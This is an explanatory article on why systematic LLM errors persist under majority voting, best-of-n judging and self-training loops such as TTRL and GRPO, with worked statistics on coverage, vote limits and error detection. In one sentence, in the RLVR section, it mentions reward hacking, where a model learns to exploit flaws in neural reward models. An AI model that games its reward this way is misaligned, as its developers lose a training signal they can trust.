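# Systematic errors that survive best-of-n selection and self-improvement loops

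## Random slips, shared mistakes and the loops that try to remove them

A large language model generates text partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Developers can draw many answers and return the one that looks best or turns up most often, or they can train the model further on the answers that pass some test. In both cases, they expect mistakes to vary from one attempt to the next while correct work tends to agree. But a model may make the same mistake in nearly every attempt, and then picking among its attempts, or training on the favoured ones, can leave the mistake in place or entrench it. Researchers study why these systematic errors persist, when they do less harm than one would expect, and what information from outside the model removes them. Most of the experiments use open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, which researchers can download, sample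 thousands of times and retrain. The results do not automatically carry over to the strongest current systems.

### One question, many answers

Suppose a car drives 60 kilometres to a town at 30 kilometres an hour and returns by the same road at 60, and a model has to give the average speed for the whole trip. The car covers 120 kilometres in three hours, so it averages 40 kilometres an hour. A model that uses this method can still slip. It might add the hours wrongly and get 30 on one attempt, then divide wrongly and get 42 on another. *Self-Explore* (2024), a paper on training models with their own solutions, includes a real example in which a solution to a school problem adds 0.04 instead of subtracting it. A model that takes the mean of the two speeds gets 45, and will get 45 again on the next attempt, even though its arithmetic is correct.

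How hard a mistake is for the procedures below to remove depends on how often it recurs, whatever its kind. A sign error that appeared in every attempt would be as hard to remove by repetition as a misconception about averages. A *sample*, or *rollout*, is one complete answer drawn at random from a model for a given question. A *systematic error* is a mistake that appears in nearly all of a model's samples for a question, or that follows the same rule across many questions. In the strictest case, a *self-consistent error*, every sample gives the same wrong answer.

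Samples vary because a model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It computes a score for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The program divides each score by the temperature T before the conversion, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% keep those values at T = 1 and move to about 69% and 31% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A higher temperature makes samples more varied, but it never makes a less likely token overtake a likelier one at any single step.

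Early tokens steer later ones, so small differences grow into different chains of reasoning, and many chains can end in the same final answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, write the probability of a final answer as a sum over all the reasoning paths that lead to it:

p(answer) = Σ p(path, answer | question), summed over paths.

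These probabilities, across all possible final answers to a question, make up the model's *answer distribution*. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) illustrates how much the shape of this distribution can differ between problems. On one problem, a model might answer 42 with probability 70% and 105 with probability 30%. On another, it might answer 111, 1, 2 or 702, with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The correct answer can't be identified from the shape of either distribution.

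At a minimum, a set of samples should include a correct answer. *Coverage*, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which a set of k samples does so. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses it to track what repeated sampling can achieve. If each sample is correct with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − s)^k. At s = 5%, this chance is 40% after ten samples and 99.4% after a hundred.

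The formula applies to a single problem, and using it with an average success rate over many problems can be misleading. If a model always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 50%. The formula then predicts 99.9% coverage at ten samples, but true coverage stays at 50% however many samples are drawn. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, in general, coverage approaches one minus the fraction of problems the model never solves as the number of samples grows. An experiment can't establish that a model never solves a problem. It can only record an *unreached problem*, one with no correct sample within a stated number of attempts. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand will go unreached in a hundred attempts about nine times out of ten.

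### Picking one answer

A deployed system has to return a single answer, usually without an answer key. Choosing by *majority vote* takes the fewest resources. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, calling it self-consistency. A program samples a set of solutions, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer, even if that answer has less than half the votes, as 111 would above. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to its one correct answer, whereas faulty routes are less likely to lead to the same answer. The method needs no labels, second model or training, only final answers that a program can compare. Agreement among the samples is its only information about correctness. Extra samples average out the randomness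 of individual draws, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct, as the derivation in *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) shows. A question whose most common answer is wrong has a *wrong majority*.

*Best-of-n* draws n samples and returns the one that a *judge* scores highest. The judge is also a model, either a reward model, which outputs a score, or a language model prompted to give a grade. Its information about correctness comes from whatever went into it, such as human comparisons between answers, so its scores are an uncertain guide to which answers are right. Komiyama and colleagues, among others, count voting as a form of best-of-n. The two are worth distinguishing because a good judge can pick out a correct answer that occurs only once in a hundred samples, which a vote cannot do.

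Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n with a judge needs fewer samples than voting. If Δ is the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of its nearest rival, voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples and best-of-n needs on the order of 1/Δ. For a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 100 samples for voting and 10 for best-of-n. The proof assumes that the correct answer is already the most likely one and that the judge gives its top score only to that answer, but a systematic error can make either assumption false.

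A *verifier* is a procedure outside the model that checks answers, such as a comparison with a reference answer, a program test or a proof checker. With a sound verifier, a system can return any sample that passes, so its coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) becomes the share it solves. Bay and Yearick regard such checks as the exception, because most work has nothing comparable to the test suites for code, the proof assistants for formal proofs or the answer keys for some numerical questions. Even a test suite is finite, so a wrong program can pass it.

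### Training on the model's own answers

Unlike selection, which leaves the model unchanged, training changes the distribution of answers the model produces. The *base model* is the model before the training under discussion.

In rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning, a developer samples many solutions to each training problem, removes duplicates, compares each final answer with the known one, and trains the model to reproduce the solutions that match. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of the resulting training data, in which several solutions to one problem reach the answer 10 through different equations. The developer can then sample from the improved model and repeat the process, as in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025). Because the answer key usually covers only the last line, solutions with faulty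 reasoning but a correct final answer also enter the training set. If every sampled solution to a problem has a wrong final answer, that problem adds no training text.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop that has no answer key. The model writes four responses to a prompt and grades each from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. Unless their grades tie, the best-graded and worst-graded responses form a pair, and a method called direct preference optimization raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The updated model then writes and grades the next round. Human judgment enters at the start, through 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 sample gradings that agree with human rankings, and after that the information about quality comes from the model being trained.

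A vote can replace the grade. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer an unlabelled question 64 times and treat the most common answer as a provisional label. A sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches that label and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded samples more likely. Agreement is again the only evidence of correctness, so the loop *sharpens* the answer distribution, moving probability toward answers the model already favours. When the majority is wrong, the distribution can collapse onto the wrong answer. Training a model on its own samples, guided by its own judgment or by agreement among the samples, is called *self-training*.

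*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses a similar loop with a verifier in it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name. RLVR replaces the reward model that developers had been building from human preferences with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used the method on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, the model must give its final answer in a set format so that a rule can compare it with the known result. For programming contests, a compiler and a set of test cases check the code. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this part of the training because, over a long run, a model can learn to exploit their flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. A verifier's result is an *external signal*, meaning information about correctness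 that does not come from the model being improved.

### Why an all-wrong group teaches nothing

Both DeepSeek and Zuo and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model produces a group of G samples, and each sample receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for every sample by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

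advantage of sample i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

A positive advantage makes the sample more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose two samples out of eight are correct, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct sample gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

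Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how large the update is in between. For every sample there is a direction in which to shift the model's parameters so as to make that sample more probable. With k correct samples in the group, the first GRPO update on a fresh group, leaving aside the algorithm's safeguards against large changes, equals

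(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average direction of the correct samples − average direction of the wrong ones).

The multiplier is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single correct sample, and zero for none. The chance that all G samples in a group are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the problem. At p = 5%, about two groups in three have a multiplier of zero when G = 8, and about one in 27 when G = 64. At p = 0 every group does, whatever its size. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the region of problems at or near zero success the dead zone.

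Training systems differ in how they handle silent groups, where every sampled answer to a problem gets the same reward. *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and samples new problems until the batch is full, which saves computation but tends to throw out the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead proposes drawing more samples for those problems, which works only when p, the model's chance of solving the problem, is above zero.

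When every sample in a group is wrong, the group's own rewards don't indicate how to improve the model, but the model can still change in two ways. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty can still move the parameters when every advantage is zero. Also, because all problems share one set of parameters, training on a problem with mixed results may change the answers to a problem that never produced a correct sample. Every advantage is also zero when a vote supplies the rewards and all eight samples give the same wrong answer, because each sample matches the vote and earns 1.

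### Three ways an error survives

If a model answers the car question a hundred times, it might give 45 in sixty samples, the correct 40 in thirty, and scattered other answers in the remaining ten. A majority vote would pick 45, and training on the majority answer would reward the sixty wrong samples. A verifier would identify 40 as the correct answer.

When a judge replaces the vote, the scoring can cause errors. A judge may rate a fluent solution that ends in 45 above a clumsy one that ends in 40, even when most samples end in 40. If the judge is the same model, or learned from similar text, it may make the same mistake about averages. Drawing more samples then also produces more wrong solutions, any of which might get the highest score.

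Sometimes all hundred samples give 45 and the right answer, 40, never appears, so no vote or judge can select it. A verifier can reject every sample, which is useful to know, but a bare rejection does not supply the right answer. Rejection sampling keeps nothing from this problem, and GRPO learns nothing from it because every sample gets the same reward. Whether 40 appears depends partly on how many samples are drawn. A thousand might include a single 40, and the problem would then be recognising it. Otherwise, something has to change what the model generates. The ten cases below follow the same order, from right answers that lose the vote, to those that a judge passes over, to those that never appear.

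## Ten thousand samples of one problem

A correct answer can appear in many samples and still lose the vote. Measuring how often this happens takes many samples of each problem. In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for each of 128 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They used two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and kept the prompt and settings fixed so that only the random draws differed. Both models are far weaker than current ones, but the published samples let other researchers study how voting behaves with very large numbers of samples.

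On MATH, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, when only two of the 128 problems had no correct sample. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of picking an answer without an answer key: a majority vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The method that gained most from the extra samples improved from 40.5% to 41.4%, for a total of 53 problems solved. On another 73 problems, it returned a wrong answer even though the model had produced the correct one at least once.

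Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses after bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller model's GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer and found valid reasoning in 96. Even on the five problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound and only one was faulty. The other three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. The larger model never gave the key's wrong answer in 10,000 samples, so this was the only GSM8K problem it was scored as never solving. They did not check MATH solutions, where guesses may be more common.

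### The limits of coverage and voting

If each sample of a problem is correct with probability p, the chance that n independent samples include a correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is above zero, this chance tends to 1 as n grows, and it reaches 95% after about 3/p samples. If 10,000 samples in a row fail, that is good evidence that p is below about 3 in 10,000.

The limit of a majority vote follows from the law of large numbers. As n grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. Let Δ be the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. If every answer's share stays within Δ/2 of its probability, the most likely answer wins. In their proof that voting converges, Komiyama and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed share strays from the true probability. The chance that a given answer's share is off by Δ/2 or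 more is at most

2 × exp(−nΔ²/2),

and this falls to zero as n grows. On any one problem, then, the accuracy of the vote tends to 1 if the most likely answer is correct and to 0 if it is not. Over a whole benchmark, it tends to the share of problems whose most likely answer is correct. Bay and Yearick, who derive both limits in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this share the modal ceiling, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution.

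The derivation doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so extra samples confirm a wrong majority as quickly as a right one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) expresses this with a *vote margin*, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. When the margin is negative, more samples make the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer. A system can estimate the gap between the two leading answers from a small batch of samples, but it can't tell without labels whether the leading answer is correct.

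### Concentrated and scattered errors

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.2, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and three other wrong answers with probability 0.1 each. Twenty samples include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.8^20, or 0.988. But the correct answer gets more votes than the most likely wrong answer in only about 3% of batches of twenty, and in fewer than one in a thousand batches of a hundred. Voting is therefore less accurate here than taking a single sample, which is correct 20% of the time.

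If the correct answer stays at 0.2 and the errors are spread over eight wrong answers at 0.1 each, the model is wrong as often as before and coverage is the same, but the correct answer is now the most likely one. With 400 samples, it wins the vote more than 99% of the time.

| | Concentrated errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | eight at 0.1 |
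| Coverage with 20 samples | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Result of the vote with many samples | wrong | correct |

The success rate therefore doesn't determine whether voting works on a problem. A correct answer with 20% of the votes can win if the wrong answers are split among many alternatives, but one with 45% loses if a single wrong answer has 50%. Only a success rate above one half guarantees that the vote will be right given enough samples.

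### Measured gaps

Bay and Yearick looked for the same pattern in two sets of published samples. The first was the 2024 collection from Brown and colleagues. Bay and Yearick could recompute its votes for GSM8K but not for MATH, because their program could read only numerical answers and many MATH answers are algebraic expressions. The second set, from the AI company Hugging Face, has 256 samples for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The samples came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion parameters.

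| Benchmark and model | Samples per problem | One sample | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Voting is more accurate than a single sample in every row, by 18 percentage points for the smallest model, but its accuracy is well below coverage. With the 8-billion-parameter model, on about one in eight GSM8K problems and more than four in ten MATH-500 problems, the samples include a correct answer but a wrong one gets the most votes.

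Voting often works because the wrong answers are split among many different values. The one-billion-parameter model gives the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, but voting selects the correct answer on 45%. On the 25% that make up the difference, the correct answer wins with less than half the votes, as in the second example above.

The vote on MATH-500 levels off at about 64 samples. Bay and Yearick connect this to the small number of answers the model chooses among. They compute an effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each distinct answer to a problem. Ten equally likely answers count as ten, while rare answers add very little. The concentrated example above has an effective number of 3.1 and the scattered one 8.3. On MATH-500, the median effective number is about thirteen in 256 samples. A plain count of distinct answers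 would usually be higher, since it would include every one-off answer in full.

Bay and Yearick suggest drawing roughly as many samples as there are effective answers, or a small multiple of that. This can fail when two answers are nearly tied. If one has a probability of 51% and the other 49%, the effective number is about two, but telling which is more likely takes thousands of samples. The gap between the two leading answers is a better guide to how many samples a vote needs.

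Their paper's title also states that more sampling hurts, which is true of individual problems where the majority answer is wrong. A benchmark also includes problems where extra samples help, and in the MATH-500 data the overall result stayed flat rather than declining. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) found a similar plateau on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where going from 100 to 2,000 samples did not improve the accuracy of majority voting.

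Coverage keeps rising for much longer, though slowly. For a single problem, each extra batch of samples cuts the chance of having missed the answer by the same factor. Across a benchmark, the easy problems are solved early and the hard ones remain, so each further improvement takes more samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow overall rise to this spread of difficulty. In the 2024 MATH results, the share of problems with no correct sample fell about elevenfold, from 17.1% to 1.6%, while the number of samples grew a hundredfold. Each halving of that share therefore took nearly four times as many samples.

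### Newer reasoning models

Komiyama and colleagues estimated the voting limit for 11 more recent open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using at least 80 samples per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was right in 74.4% of single samples and 90.0% in the limit, so three problems remain wrong however many votes are taken. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, voting raised the same model's accuracy only from 64.2% to 72.2%. All six models with results on both tests gained more from voting on AIME. One likely reason is that AIME answers can be any whole number up to 999, so errors can be spread over many values, whereas a multiple-choice question has only three wrong options.

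A small set of samples often contains no correct answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 recent competition questions to three open reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. With 16 samples per question, the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time and coverage was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a correct answer in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the other cases, no method of choosing among the 16 samples could have helped.

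Ma and Zhang then tested how consistently the models repeated their wrong answers by comparing each vote with eight more samples from the same model. Among the wrong votes, at least five of the eight new samples repeated the wrong answer in 31% of cases, and all eight did so in 8%. In 65% of cases, no answer reached five. Most of the wrong answers had therefore won by narrow leads over several alternatives, and only a small minority came close to being self-consistent errors. Replacing the original answer whenever at least five of the eight new samples agreed on a different one raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The wrong votes came from only 57 distinct questions, so their shares are rough.

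### Independent samples with a shared error

Independent samples from a model can cluster around a few final answers if the distribution they are drawn from is lopsided. Similarly, a loaded die may land on six in most throws, although no throw affects the next. Yet explanations of wrong majorities often blame a lack of independence. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026), for example, infers from this kind of clustering that a model's samples are not independent.

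Suppose the model answers the car question with 45, the wrong average speed, with probability 60%. If samples are independent given the question, two of them both give 45 with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and seeing 45 in one sample leaves the probability for the next at 60%. Samples can share an error without depending on each other because they come from the same answer distribution. Either explanation is consistent with the gap that Cai and colleagues measured. With 24 samples per GSM8K problem from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the vote was right on 94.5% of problems, and the correct answer was among the two most common on 97.3%.

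Bay and Yearick tested whether samples were actually dependent using the MATH-500 data, which contain five separate runs of 256 samples per problem. If something about a run pushed all its samples toward success or failure, a problem's success rate would vary between runs by more than chance allows. They found a correlation of about 0.0007 between samples within a run, which is negligible.

A much larger correlation appears when someone pools the results from many problems. In the earlier example of a test on which the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, two samples of a randomly chosen problem always match in correctness, so their correlation is 1, although on each problem the samples are independent. In general, if s is the average success rate and the success rate p varies from problem to problem, the correlation is

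r = variance of p / (s(1 − s)).

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, r is 0.47. Bay and Yearick use it to work out how much n samples of one problem reveal about the model's average accuracy on a benchmark. Mark each sample 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Each mark has variance s(1 − s), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of r·s(1 − s). Adding these and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average mark:

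s(1 − s) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

A set of m samples, each from a different randomly chosen problem, would have variance s(1 − s)/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of samples*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/r. With r at 0.47, ten thousand samples of one GSM8K problem give about as much information about average accuracy as one sample from each of two problems. To make a benchmark score more precise, it is therefore better to add problems than samples.

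The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. It describes how precisely one can estimate accuracy. It doesn't show whether a vote will pick the right answer, because r depends only on which samples are right or wrong. In both the concentrated and scattered examples, 20% of samples are right, so a benchmark built from either kind of problem would give the same r. With enough samples, voting would fail on every problem in the concentrated benchmark and succeed on every problem in the scattered one.

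### Varied prompts in a mathematics competition

The formula nevertheless appears in discussions of voting. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes would count as only 2.6 independent ones, so a developer might try to make the votes less correlated. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested this idea in AIMO 3, the third round of a public competition for AI systems that solve olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each entry had five hours on a single graphics processor to answer 50 problems.

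Nitarach's system used gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active per token. The model attempted each problem up to eight times and could run Python code. The system stopped early if four attempts agreed, and it gave somewhat more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident. Over 21 runs with the same prompt for all eight attempts, the system averaged 39.3 correct answers out of 50, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

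Nitarach then wrote three alternative prompts, telling the model to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem before solving it. A mix of five attempts with the original prompt and one with each alternative scored 40. A mix with three attempts on the original prompt also scored 40, and an even split among the four prompts scored 38.

The scores don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more varied prompts make performance worse, because each mix had a single run and all three results lie within one standard deviation of the baseline. A single run can mislead. Another prompt Nitarach tried, which told the model to begin with code, scored 41 at first, then 38 and 34 on repeats. The experiment showed no benefit from varied prompts, but it could not have detected a gain or loss of one point.

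As an explanation, Nitarach proposes that random sampling at a high temperature had already removed the correlation between attempts. The evidence is a set of 19 correlation estimates from individual problems, all of them negative. But the estimator can't give any other result. If v of N votes on a problem are correct, it compares the share of pairs in which both votes are correct, v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)), with the square of the success rate, which it takes from the same votes as v/N. The difference is always

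−(v/N)(1 − v/N) / (N − 1).

The estimator then divides by (v/N)(1 − v/N), which leaves −1/(N − 1) whatever the votes were. Eight votes give −0.143 and three give −0.5, the same values as in Nitarach's results. The estimates depend only on the number of votes, so they give no information about correlation.

Varied prompts could still help by changing the answer distribution. A vote over several prompts tends to pick the answer with the highest average probability across them. Suppose the original prompt gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, while another prompt gives them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. An even mix gives 0.4 and 0.35, so the vote favors the correct answer. If the other prompt leads to the same mistake just as often, mixing changes nothing, and if it is weaker, mixing may turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Nitarach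 also used each of the three alternative prompts for all eight attempts. The scores were 37, 39 and 36, all below the baseline average, again with one run each.

Coverage is easier to raise, because a new prompt only has to produce the right answer once. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, added different solution ideas to the prompt for each sample. With 100 samples per MATH problem from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, coverage rose from 73% to 76% when the model wrote its own ideas, and to 79% when four models supplied them. The same changes did not consistently improve accuracy under a majority vote.

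The AIMO 3 results also leave room for a better way of choosing answers. According to an analysis by the competition's hosts, gpt-oss-120b covered about 45.5 of the 50 problems with 20 samples and about 49 with 100. Voting averaged about six points less than the 20-sample figure. Nitarach attributes the gap to selection, although part of it arises because voting used eight attempts rather than 20. Changing the model made a larger difference than any change of prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with eight attempts and scored 26 in a single run with 32, because the fixed time limit left less time for each attempt.

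Temperature is another way to vary the samples. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) reports that mixing several temperatures usually adds only a little coverage over one well-chosen temperature. More varied sampling might raise the limit of a majority vote by scattering the wrong answers, but it might also make the correct answer rarer. Bay and Yearick have specified an experiment to test this, with at least 200 problems and 256 samples per problem at each of several settings, but left it for later work. They predict that settings with less concentrated answers will have a higher voting limit.

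## The same wrong answer, from one model and from many

A self-consistent error, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer, is easy to mistake for a reliable answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often these errors occur on short factual questions from the science dataset SciQ and the trivia dataset TriviaQA. For each question, they recorded the model's greedy answer, the one it gives at temperature zero, and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if even one differed.

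They tested nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The totals do not show whether large and small models fail on the same questions. A larger model might correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors but make new ones on questions the smaller model answered inconsistently.

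A model that gives the same wrong answer in 15 samples may still be able to answer differently. A wrong answer with a probability of 95% appears in all 15 samples 46% of the time. The chance of a match also depends on the temperature. Suppose a single token decides between two answers, and the wrong one has a probability of 80% at T = 1. At T = 0.5, its probability rises to 94%, and the chance that all 15 samples are wrong rises from about 4% to 40%. The same models would probably show fewer self-consistent errors at a higher temperature.

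High agreement can mislead even when it is not unanimous. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples on GPQA-Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples per question in each run. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, agreement exceeded 80% in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The percentages are approximate because students on a graduate course submitted the runs without logging the exact model versions.

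### Detecting a mistake that never varies

Tan and colleagues tested whether four kinds of detector could tell wrong answers from right ones. They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

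One of the detectors, semantic entropy, draws ten samples, groups them by meaning and computes

−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of samples in each group. The result is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they spread out. Two other detectors use the average probability of the tokens in the answer, and the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked about its own answer. The fourth is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, meaning the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Tan and colleagues trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC scores were:

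| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own true-or-false judgment | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.46 mostly because of how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They picked wrong answers on which the samples agreed, while the right answers in the comparison included some on which the samples varied, so the right answers looked slightly less certain than the wrong ones. The other rows are more informative because those detectors do not measure agreement and still lost accuracy. The probe kept the most accuracy, so the hidden state carries some information about these errors that is missing from the samples.

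Tan and colleagues built the combined probe in the last row by giving a second model the question and the first model's answer. They trained another probe on the second model's hidden state and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The second model does not have to write anything, so this takes much less compute than sampling from it. Both probes still need an external signal, the training labels, to learn which hidden states go with errors.

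Using a second model from a different family increased the gain, but using a larger one increased it more. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised this to 0.836, and a Llama model of similar size raised it to 0.845. The 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the best weighting gave the original model's probe no weight and scored 0.869.

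### The effect of reasoning on repeated errors

Newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examined the effect of this reasoning in two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Comparing a newer reasoning model with an older model would not isolate that effect, because the two also differ in size and training. Each Qwen3 model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

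Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a problem has n wrong samples, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the *collision index* is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers.

Suppose a model gets the car question wrong in six of eight samples, answering 45 four times, 42 once and 30 once. There are 30 ordered pairs of wrong samples, and the answers match in 12 of them, so C is 0.4. If all six were 45, C would be 1. The index leaves out correct samples, so it measures how concentrated the errors are rather than how many there are. Althoubi averaged it over the problems with at least two wrong samples.

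| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC, an easier competition | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond, four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.13. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise about once in a thousand times. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they share models and benchmarks. Four of the rises could be chance when taken alone, so the evidence is that all ten go in the same direction.

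Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the two averages cover different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 117 problems without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Those 25 might be problems with one especially likely wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that had at least two wrong samples in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.12, almost the same as before.

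Althoubi also found that the 8B model produced 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes would produce fewer distinct wrong answers even if its errors were just as scattered.

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but turning reasoning on also leaves fewer problems where a wrong answer has a realistic chance of winning the vote. Althoubi counted these as the problems with at most three correct samples out of eight. Their share fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 37% to 14%. For the 8B model, it fell from 80% to 17% on AIME, but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA-Diamond.

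The two effects roughly cancelled in a wider comparison on MATH-500 of four reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and four non-reasoning models. Voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. But the reasoning models had much less room to improve, and voting removed about a quarter of single-sample errors in both groups. When only one to three of the eight samples were right, the correct answer won the vote in 10% of cases for the reasoning models and 14% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

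### Weighting votes by confidence

A vote could also give more weight to samples in which the model seems confident. Each sample i gets a weight wᵢ, and the system returns the answer with the largest total weight:

score of answer a = Σ wᵢ, summed over the samples that give a.

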